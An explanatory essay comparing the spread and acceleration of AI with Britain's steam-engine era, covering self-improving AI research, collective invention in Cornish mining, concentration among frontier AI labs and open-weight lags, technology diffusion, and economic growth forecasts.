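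In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data would help, but AI companies hold most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up AI development.

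A temporary acceleration is also possible. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient would cut the total cost by just under half. Progress would look rapid for a while and then stall until AI or people improved the other process.

### Fields that need physical experiments

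An acceleration in AI software does not necessarily spread to the rest of science and industry. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A computer can check a faster algorithm in minutes or hours, but checking a new battery or crop requires making it and waiting to see how it performs. AI might therefore improve itself quickly at work that computers can check, but much more slowly at other work.

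*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models such fields by splitting research effort into thinking, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

R = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The weight of 0.7 is the share of American research and development spending that goes to labour. It may be too high, because research staff do physical work as well as thinking. The formula also sets the elasticity of substitution at one, so extra thinking can always make up for a lack of laboratories. The next table holds laboratories fixed and compares this assumption with an elasticity of 0.5.

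| Increase in thinking | Research effort, elasticity of 1 | Research effort, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 25 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 126 times | 3.3 times |

Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to choose between these columns, and it probably differs between fields. Mathematicians need hardly any equipment. Chemists may be able to replace some experiments with simulations, but only where they already understand the chemistry well enough to trust the results.

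These fields also lack a feedback loop, because a better battery does not create more battery researchers the way better AI software creates more AI researchers. Their progress would depend on AI labour from outside the field and on the supply of laboratories, test plants and materials, much as high-pressure steam was impractical until boilers improved.

Robots could run laboratories day and night, and more laboratories could test more ideas at once. But some experiments take a fixed time. Adding AI researchers would not shorten a medical trial that follows patients for five years, unless they found an earlier sign that the treatment works.

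## Many dispersed inventors and a few frontier laboratories

Inventors in industrial Britain were mostly craftsmen and engineers running their own businesses, whereas a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. The concentration of research affects how many ideas people try, how fast the good ones spread, and how easily anyone could slow the work down.

### Britain's engineers and mechanics

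*The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2012) divides the people behind Britain's technical progress into three groups. Major inventors made the breakthroughs, tweakers improved them and adapted them to new uses, and implementers built, installed and maintained the machines. Watt needed all three groups, and in 1765 he complained that smith-work was his main obstacle in building engines. His later success depended on John Wilkinson, who could bore accurate cylinders, and on inventive employees such as William Murdoch.

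Tweakers and implementers belonged to the most skilled 3 to 5% of the workforce, a group of tens of thousands. Most left no record, so Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected biographies of 759 people born between 1660 and 1830 who did leave one, using dictionaries of engineers, Victorian biographies and histories of particular industries. People could qualify through a patent or any mention of an improvement to existing technology, but not through a purely commercial career. All were men except Elenor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone.

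Two-thirds of the inventors whose training is known had served an apprenticeship, and about a quarter had attended university. Of those whose livelihood is known, 78% owned a business for at least part of their careers. Many never took out a patent.

| Patents taken out | People | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 304 | 40% |
| 1 | 192 | 25% |
| 2–5 | 185 | 24% |
| 6–10 | 43 | 6% |
| More than 10 | 35 | 5% |

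Patents were expensive, and courts often failed to uphold them. Many engineers earned more from a reputation for good work, and some kept their methods secret. The textile inventors were more likely to patent than the instrument makers (81% did so at least once, compared with 35%), so a history of invention based on patents would give too much weight to textiles.

Just over half of the British inventors in the sample published technical work or belonged to a scientific or professional society, but only about a tenth of the textile inventors did. The overall share probably overstates how open British inventors were, because those who published or joined societies were easier to find two centuries later.

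### Many hands on one engine

In 1983, Robert Allen coined the term "collective invention" for a practice in which competing firms freely share their designs and results, and each builds on what the others have learned. His example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. Ironmasters there shared details of their blast furnaces, which became steadily taller and hotter and used less fuel.

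Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, found the same practice in the copper and tin mines of Cornwall. The mines needed steam engines to pump out water but had to bring their coal from Wales, so fuel use mattered a great deal. Engineers measured an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal.

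| Engine | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|
| Newcomen engine improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 9.45 |
| Watt's engine, early version | 18 |
| Watt's engine, mature version | 26 |
| Average Cornish engine, about 1821 | 28 |
| Best Cornish engines, about 1821 | 47 |
| Average Cornish engine, early 1840s | over 50 |
| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | over 100 |

Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, held a patent from 1769 to 1800 on the separate condenser, which produced most of the fuel saving. They charged mines a third of the money saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. At the duties in the table, a mine that had been spending £100 on coal would have paid £36 for coal and £21 to Boulton and Watt.

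Mine owners welcomed these terms at first but came to resent them. Cornish engineers also could not use their own improvements without a licence. Jonathan Hornblower built an engine in 1781 that used the same steam in two cylinders in turn, but according to Nuvolari, Boulton and Watt obstructed its development. Some mines installed unlicensed engines, and the legal dispute lasted until 1799, when the courts upheld the patent. The patent expired a year later, and Cornish mines never ordered another engine from the firm.

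For about a decade after the expiry, the mines enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design, operation and performance of each engine, so that everyone could see which ones worked best. Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine at about the same time and let others copy it. From the early 1820s to the early 1840s, average duty rose by about 2.5% a year. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on the engines in 1844, found it difficult to say who had made which improvement.

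Mine investors and engineers in Cornwall had unusually good reasons to share what they knew about engines. Theory was a poor guide to engine design, so engineers learned mostly from other engines. Investors often owned shares in several mines and profited when all of them pumped more cheaply. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, and a good result in the monthly report helped an engineer win the next job. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, although Nuvolari considers theirs the most vital engineering community in the country.

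While engineers were sharing results, mining was also expanding quickly, which gave them many new engines to build and learn from. Average duty slowly declined when the industry shrank after the 1850s. The effect of the monthly report is also hard to separate from that of Trevithick's design. Still, two decades of small improvements by many people are good evidence that dispersed inventors could advance a technology quickly when they could see one another's results.

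The evidence that Watt's patent held steam back is weaker. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine claimed that it delayed the Industrial Revolution by as much as two decades, but Selgin and Turner (2006), in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist*, say this claim rests on a distorted history. Their 2011 article, *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, attributes the late arrival of high-pressure engines partly to a widespread belief that they were too dangerous. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually agreed to license their technology. MacLeod and Nuvolari (2016), in *Inventive Activities, Patents and Early Industrialisation*, report that historians still disagree about whether patent systems helped invention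 in this period.

### The companies at the AI frontier

Few companies build models close to the frontier. The table lists a strong model from each of six developers in the first half of 2026, with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Developer | Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 |
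| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | April 2026 | 150.2 |

The first four developers are American and the last two are Chinese. The ranking among the American companies is uncertain because each index score has a margin of error of several points.

Cost keeps the number of developers small. Epoch AI estimates how many computer operations went into training some of these companies' earlier models, though it calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The next table converts these estimates to dollars on the assumption that an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

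| Model | Operations in training | H100 hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 4 million | $8 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 46 million | $92 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 347 million | $690 million |

The full cost of developing a model is much higher than that of its final training run, because companies also pay for staff, data, experiments and failed runs. At OpenAI in 2024, final training used only about a tenth of research compute. If the same was true of GPT-5, the total came to nearly $1 billion.

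Companies that own many chips can also try more ideas. In principle, the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had in late 2025 could do all the computation for GPT-5 in under two days. A company with 10,000 H100s would need all of them for more than six months.

Following the leaders takes much less computation than leading. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower, with about an eleventh of the computation. Grok 4 used several times as much computation as GPT-5 but scored lower, so using more computation does not guarantee a lead.

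### How far open models trail

Moonshot publishes the parameters (weights) of its Kimi models, so anyone can download and run them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. An estimate from October 2025 put the lag at about three months.

Later estimates of the lag are mostly longer, but they cover particular skills, so they don't show that the general gap has widened since May. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October, the leading open model for hacking and cyber defence, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance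 from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests cyber skills, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

This kind of lag measures how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are now. Open developers may need more or less time than that to reach the current frontier. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, catching up would take about twice as long as the four-month lag.

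*How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. But some private testers may have run open models through outside providers that made them perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. A lag of roughly half a year fits most of this evidence.

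### Concentration and the speed of progress

Concentrating research in a few firms helps most when firms keep secrets. Suppose n firms each do an equal part of an industry's research, and a fraction q of what each one learns reaches all the others. If no two firms make the same discovery, each firm can use

share of all discoveries = (1 + (n − 1) × q) / n

| Findings that reach other firms | Share each firm can use, 5 firms | Share each firm can use, 100 firms |
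|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 28% | 11% |
| 50% | 60% | 51% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% |

If firms share nothing, a firm in the concentrated industry has 20 times as many discoveries to work with as a firm in the dispersed one. When firms share nearly everything, as the Cornish mines did, the number of firms hardly matters. If a hundred firms share half of their findings, each knows more than a firm in an industry of five that share a tenth.

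Leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, but secrecy does not seem to give them a long lead. Rivals can hire their staff, make the same discoveries independently, or train a model on the outputs of a better one (distillation). Improvements spread much faster inside a company, because thousands of copies of a model can start using them at once.

Some experiments also require large budgets. Suppose an idea can be tested only with a training run that costs $100 million. Five companies with $200 million each could run ten such tests. A hundred companies with $10 million each would have the same total budget, but none of them could run even one. A Cornish mine, by contrast, could try a new valve or boiler on an engine it needed anyway.

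Having few firms raises the risk that all of them overlook the same idea. If each independent team has a 5% chance of trying an unusual approach that turns out to work, the chance that at least one of four teams tries it is 19%. With 100 teams it is over 99%. A large company can reduce this risk by running several teams. Four companies with five independent teams each would have a 64% chance, but teams that share managers, chips and a successful product are unlikely to be fully independent. Cornish engineers kept building rival designs long after Trevithick's became standard, which Nuvolari thinks probably protected them from settling too early on an inferior one.

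Concentration therefore tends to speed up progress as long as the current approach to AI keeps improving with more computation. If that approach stopped working, a more dispersed industry would probably find a replacement sooner. Either way, companies that depend on the same few suppliers of chips and power can all be delayed at once.

A small number of firms could also slow down deliberately. If each company has a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them do is 66% with four companies and 12% with twenty. Governments also have fewer companies to restrain. For example, the temporary US export controls on a Claude model in 2026 needed to cover only one. Nobody could have slowed steam power in Britain in this way. Even with a patent and the support of the courts, Boulton and Watt could not stop Cornish mines from installing engines that infringed it.

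But each company has a strong reason to continue if it expects its rivals to. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 within eleven days of one another, so a company that paused alone could lose its position within weeks.

Developers outside an agreement limit what it can achieve. Suppose the leading companies all stopped training new models for a year and open developers carried on. If open developers needed four to eight months to reach the old frontier, the world's most capable models would arrive only four to eight months later than otherwise. The delay would be longer if open developers rely on distillation, because they would soon run out of better models to learn from. A short delay could still be useful. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as time for cyber defenders to prepare before attackers can get the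 same abilities without safeguards.

### Building models and adapting them

A few owners also controlled some British technologies. A single syndicate controlled the Newcomen engine until 1733, and about a hundred were built in that time. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) uses a list of 2,279 engines erected during the century, of which 479 were Watt's. Another count, based on Boulton and Watt's own papers, gives 449. The firm thus supplied about a fifth of the century's engines, although it entered the market only in the last quarter of the century. Engine building became far more competitive after the firm's patent expired, according to *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*.

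The contrast between the two periods is also smaller once AI's users are included. Most of Britain's 759 engineers were tweakers and implementers, but the four or five AI companies they are compared with are the equivalent of major inventors. Millions of people now write instructions for AI models, connect them to other software and find out which tasks the models do well. Many of these people resemble the millwrights and mechanics who made Watt's engine useful in a particular mine or mill.

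But they have less control over the technology than those mechanics did. A Cornish engineer could alter the engine itself, and others could copy the change. People who use a closed model can change what surrounds it but not its parameters, and their discoveries improve the model only if its developer learns of and acts on them.

Open-weight models restore some of that freedom. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can modify them for their own needs but can also remove the safeguards. Nuvolari, in *Open source software development*, treats open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, as another case of collective invention. Open models are only partly similar, because publishing a model's parameters does not by itself reveal the data and methods that produced it. Outsiders can adapt such a model cheaply,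 but building its successor still takes millions of dollars' worth of computation.

People can already do a lot with AI models on small budgets. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on versions that had not yet received them, for roughly $1,000 each. Dispersed users can therefore find uses, including harmful ones, that the model's developer never planned, and they could keep doing so with the models they already have even if every frontier laboratory stopped training new ones.

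## How fast the technology spreads in use

Anyone with an internet connection can try a new AI model the day its developer releases it, but they may take years to work out what to do with it, and their employer may take longer. Writers on AI use "diffusion" to mean both getting access to the technology and learning to use it, which is one reason they disagree about whether AI is spreading quickly.

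The word covers three things. First access is the point at which a technology becomes available to a person, firm or country. The share of users is the fraction of potential users who have taken it up at all. Depth of use is how much of their activity those users do with it. Multiplying the three gives the technology's part in the economy:

share of work done with it = share of workers with access × share of those who use it × share of users' work done with it

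If 95% of workers have access to the technology, 40% of those use it, and users do 5% of their work with it, it helps with 1.9% of all work. Giving everyone else access would raise that to only 2%, while tripling the share of their work that users do with it would raise it to 5.7%.

The share of users usually follows an S-shaped curve. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the method to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. The formula is

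share of users = M / (1 + e^(−v(t − h)))

Here M is the ceiling, v is the speed and h is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. The share grows slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again as it nears the ceiling. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies stop fitting this S-curve when one measures depth, or how intensively people use them. For example, a household can keep making more calls for decades after it gets its first telephone.

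### Skills, bans and coal

Steam power spread slowly even within Britain. Machines also reached other countries slowly, partly because building and running them depended on the skills of individual workers. A drawing of a spinning machine was of limited use without someone who had built one and knew how to fix it when the thread broke.

Parliament tried to keep those workers at home. From 1719 it punished people who recruited British artisans for foreign employers, and later acts banned the export of textile machinery and many tools. Parliament lifted the restrictions on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843, but skilled workers had been leaving despite the laws well before then. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire,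 was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800.

Each of these leaks spread only one person's skill, but anyone who obtains a leaked or published AI model gets all of its skill at once. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about half a year. Governments now restrict exports of AI chips, much as Parliament restricted exports of machinery. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) consider these controls modest but doubt that they can stop dangerous abilities from spreading widely, because the techniques are well known and rival states can match leading models within months.

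Early steam engines burned so much coal that they were worth using mainly where coal was very cheap. By the mid-nineteenth century, engines needed only a sixth as much coal to do the same work, so steam became worthwhile in many more places. AI also uses a lot of energy, but its users don't have to be near the power source. A firm in a country with no large data centres can rent a model over the internet.

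### Earlier arrival and shallower use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, added a measure of how much countries used each technology once they had it. They plotted, for example, telephone lines relative to the size of a country's economy over time. A late adopter's curve lies further to the right, and the size of that shift gives the adoption lag. A country that uses the technology less in the long run has a lower curve, and that shift gives the intensity of use, after allowing for income and the late start. Intensity combines the share of people who use a technology with how much each of them uses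 it, because a country can have few telephone lines per dollar of output for either reason.

The 25 technologies studied range from the mechanised spindle (invented in 1779) to the internet (1983). The average lag fell from 130 years for spindles to 47 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. The table below gives typical values, calculated from the fitted trends, for three invention dates.

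| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries (years) | Lag elsewhere (years) | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 | 79 | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 | 34 | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 | 14 | 25% |

The difference in arrival times shrank from 42 years to less than 4, while the gap in intensity of use widened. The last column is a rough guide because the trend in intensity explains only 11% of the variation outside the West. The trend in arrival lags is much clearer.

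Parliament's ban on exporting machinery can explain only part of the delay in the spread of spindles. The ban ended 64 years after the invention, less than half of the average lag, so most of the delay must have had other causes, at least in the slower countries.

A country's income depends on how intensively it uses technology. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, which reproduced about three-quarters of the increase. Late arrival of technology explained much of the widening in the nineteenth century, but less intensive use caused it in the twentieth. If AI follows the twentieth-century pattern, a country could have the newest models on the day of release and still gain little from them.

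The earlier *Five Facts*, by Comin and colleagues, was more hopeful. It found that countries' use of a given technology converged by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Both findings can be true if laggards catch up on each technology over time but face a wider gap with each new one.

More recent technologies may have reversed the trend. Fink and colleagues extended the study to 31 technologies and found average lags of 8 years for second-generation mobile networks, 7 for the third and 2 for the fourth. They also estimate that developing countries use fourth-generation networks 35% more intensively than advanced ones, and describe this as leapfrogging. But the data for these networks measure access rather than use, because they count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people who have no phone. For mobile phones themselves and for the internet, Fink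 and colleagues estimate that intensity of use in developing countries is 43% and 44% of the level in advanced economies, so the evidence that digital technology closes gaps in use is weak.

### Factories designed for steam

Even owners who could easily afford a new technology sometimes waited decades for the benefit. The economic historian Paul David showed why in a 1990 article on electric power, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

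The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, house them in lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Getting these gains usually required a new factory, and few owners would abandon a sound building for one. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new designs one site at a time.

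According to the You On AI Field Guide's *The Electric Motor Transition*, motors supplied about 5% of American factory power in 1900 and 50% in 1920, but the largest productivity gains came in the 1920s. Buteau, in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, uses David's history of electrification to argue that slow national productivity growth is poor evidence that AI is overhyped. This is a fair point, but a useless technology would also fail to raise measured productivity. Electricity's delay shows only that we can't yet tell from the statistics whether AI is useless or its gains are still to come.

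Only part of David's explanation applies to AI. If factories last 40 years and owners rebuild them only when they wear out, owners replace one in forty each year. An insurance office can reorganise its work around AI without replacing its building or computers. But it must decide who checks the AI's work, which jobs to merge and whom to hold responsible for mistakes, and it has few examples to copy. Learning how to reorganise is therefore likely to slow the spread of AI too, while old buildings should mostly slow it in factories and warehouses that need a new layout for robots.

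### AI users and hours of use

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after its release. That is about one person in seven worldwide. In the United States, 60% of adults used language models in 2026, according to Pew Research figures reported in Forward Future's *Why Don't People Care About AI Agents Yet?*.

A count of weekly users can include someone who asks one question about a recipe. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* measures use in more detail, with national surveys of Americans in late 2024.

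| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| People aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | nearly 40% |
| Workers who used it for work in the previous week | 23% |
| Workers who used it every working day | 9% |
| Share of all work hours in which it helped | 1–5% |

Dividing the last figure by the second suggests that AI helped those weekly users in between 4% and 22% of their working hours. The surveys also show that, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, people adopted AI faster overall than the personal computer or the internet, but at work only about as fast as the computer. These numbers are nearly two years old, and AI systems can now do much longer tasks, so the depth of use has probably increased.

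Companies have adopted AI more gradually than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22% of firms reported using it in July 2026, up from 18% the previous November. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argues that such growth will level off because integration is costly, regulation follows, and the last firms to adopt have the least to gain. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes this argument and accepts most of it.

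The Census figures can't show where adoption will plateau, so the next table extends the S-curve through the two observations under two ceilings, 100% and 50% of firms.

| Date | Firms using AI, ceiling of 100% | Firms using AI, ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 29% | 28% |
| July 2029 | 47% | 39% |
| July 2036 | 92% | 50% |

A year after the last observation, the two forecasts differ by about one percentage point, which a survey could easily miss. Both curves also hold the speed v constant, though better or cheaper models could raise it.

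Companies can also use AI without profiting from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of all surveyed companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The effect may have grown at companies that already had one, which would not change this share, and competition can force companies to pass gains on to customers through lower prices. Still, if many more companies had started to profit from AI, the share should have risen.

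The use of AI in one task can deepen quickly while the output that customers receive rises much less. In software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At the upper figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. People still had to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to install it.

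### The case for a human pace

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology, expect this pattern to continue. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption follows when a person or firm decides to use a product, and then comes diffusion, which may require changes to organisations, laws and social norms. Each stage has its own speed limit, so doubling the pace of invention in a laboratory does not make a hospital rewrite its procedures any sooner.

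Their reason is that most of the later limits lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Some limits also arise because developers have to learn in real conditions. Cotra and Narayanan discuss the example of self-driving cars in their debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Failures have to happen on real roads before developers can correct them, but the public may not want to take part in the experiment.

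A 2025 post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology distinguishes releasing a technology from its spread in use with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. A majority of American doctors said they used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. About 12% asked it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

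Use of reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically whether to reason at length. Users did not have to learn anything, because they no longer had to decide when to use reasoning. The post cites this as evidence that companies win users by improving products. But it also shows that depth of use can jump when developers take a task away from the user, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed human pace.

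The post also dismisses a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, arguing that people try famous products out of curiosity. It notes that growth then slowed sharply, with about 200 million users a year later. This objection is much weaker now, because the number of weekly users has since risen about sixfold, which early curiosity can't explain. The distinction between trying AI and reorganising work around it still holds.

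In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. That is slower than in explosive-growth forecasts but faster than steam, whose contribution to British growth peaked about a century after Watt's invention. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will spread somewhat faster than steam or many times faster.

### AI agents and new firms as adopters

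People who expect faster growth reply that AI agents might do the work of adoption themselves, by studying how a company operates, connecting its systems, moving its data and teaching its staff. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, so it would be a poor comparison for a capable agent. They also argue that even if slow companies never adapt, new firms built around AI could take their customers.

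How much agents could speed up adoption depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a company needs two years to adopt a system, one for technical work and one for negotiation, approval and training. Agents that did all the technical work instantly would halve the delay. To shorten it much further, they would also have to help managers, unions and regulators agree faster.

There is some evidence that agents can do large technical jobs. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that Google did not release the code or the logs, and that simple operating systems are common student projects. They still count it as part of the growing evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck. But the project did not involve replacing an existing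 system or retraining its users, the slowest part of adoption for companies.

Most companies have not got that far with agents. Deloitte reports that 11% of organisations have agents in production and 38% are running pilots. It says that failing projects tend to automate a broken process instead of redesigning it. Deloitte has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells advice on redesign, but the diagnosis closely resembles David's. OpenAI has sent its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which it would have had little reason to do if its agents could have handled the work alone in 2025.

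Reliability is another obstacle. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper urging developers to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. If an agent processes 95% of invoices correctly but nobody knows which 5% are wrong, a person must check them all, so the agent saves less time than the 95% figure suggests.

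Adoption has gone much faster inside the AI companies. At OpenAI, for example, researchers' use of coding agents rose steeply during 2026. These researchers know the technology unusually well, their employer wants them to use it, and few regulations restrict them. Their case is an exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, since it shows that people can change how they work within months under ideal conditions, but few workplaces resemble a frontier AI laboratory.

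The argument about new firms has more historical support. Esposito and Zhang found that when computers spread through the American economy, new firms added jobs while existing ones lost them. In US Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, firms that deployed industrial AI tended to lose productivity at first and gain later, and young firms again fared better than old ones. That AI was much less capable than today's, and the firms still had human managers and staff, so these results support the idea that young firms adapt faster but do not show that AI can run a company.

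Offsetting Behaviour adds that if efficient newcomers grow by taking business from laggards, a count of the firms or workers using AI will understate its importance. For example, if 10% of firms use AI deeply and each sells three times as much as an ordinary firm, together they have 25% of the market. Economists could check this by weighting adoption surveys by sales.

However, productive firms often fail to drive out unproductive ones. The same post notes that the two coexist within many industries, despite very large differences in productivity. Roots of Progress describes one cause in an Indian manufacturing district, where factory owners trust only male relatives to manage for them. Even the most efficient firms stay small, because a firm can expand only when a son or nephew is old enough to run another site. AI agents that supervised production could remove this limit, but owners who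 won't delegate to anyone but male relatives may be just as reluctant to trust software.

Competition also works only where customers can leave. Offsetting Behaviour illustrates what a small operator can do with AI by citing charts that one person made with Claude, and rates them above anything produced by Stats NZ, New Zealand's official statistics agency. The agency will not lose its role to her, because the law makes it responsible for collecting the country's statistics. Licences, public funding or the cost of building a rival similarly protect hospitals, schools, courts and electricity networks. New firms could spread AI quickly in advertising or software, but in much of the economy existing organisations would have to change before AI could spread.

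## How growth forecasts weigh the differences

Forecasters who agree that AI could replace labour and that organisations adapt slowly still predict very different growth rates. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, with Epoch AI, which has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions.

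In September 2026, the economists Benjamin Moll, of the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argued against high growth forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). They think AI's abilities are exploding and will continue to, but that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

### Starting from levels

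Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. The table extends their arithmetic.

| Income in 15 years, relative to today | Growth (% a year) | Income in 30 years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.7 | 4 times |
| 3 times | 7.6 | 9 times |
| 5 times | 11.3 | 25 times |
| 10 times | 16.6 | 100 times |

If growth accelerates late, it has to be faster to reach the same income on schedule. After five more years at 2%, income would have to grow by 6.1% a year to double in time, or by about 25% a year to rise tenfold.

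Converting a growth rate into the income it implies is a good check on careless forecasts, because 15% growth sounds less extraordinary than being a hundred times as rich within a lifetime. The check can't show that a forecast is wrong, though, because people's sense of a plausible income comes from economies that grow by about 2% a year, and the dispute is about whether AI would change that rate.

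### An explosion in a textbook model

Standard growth theory sets no upper limit on growth, as Moll and Imas emphasise. They get an explosion from a modified Solow model, the model in which undergraduates learn how investment raises output. A simple version with automation is

Y = (K/m)^m × (L/(1 − m))^(1 − m)

Here m is the share of tasks that machines do. With the number of workers fixed, doubling the machines raises output by 32% when m is 0.4 and by 87% when m is 0.9. Automation therefore weakens the diminishing returns that normally halt growth from investment.

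Automation also saves money immediately. If machines do a task at 1/x of the human cost, then

growth from automation ≈ share of tasks newly automated × ln(x)

Growth is about 11.5% when machines take over another 5% of all tasks each year at a tenth of the human cost, but only about 1.2% when they take over another 0.5% a year.

The next table shows the faster economy over eight years, as m rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Capital is initially worth three years' output, 5% of it wears out each year, and the rise in m is the only improvement in technology.

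| Year | Growth with 15% of output invested | Growth with 30% invested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 14% |
| 4 | 9% | 14% |
| 8 | 7% | 15% |

With the lower investment rate, machines become scarce as firms spread them over more and more tasks, and automating each further task saves less. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde is also very sensitive to saving, which explains the gap between the two rates in the headline.

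### The five assumptions and the bet

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth would require five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
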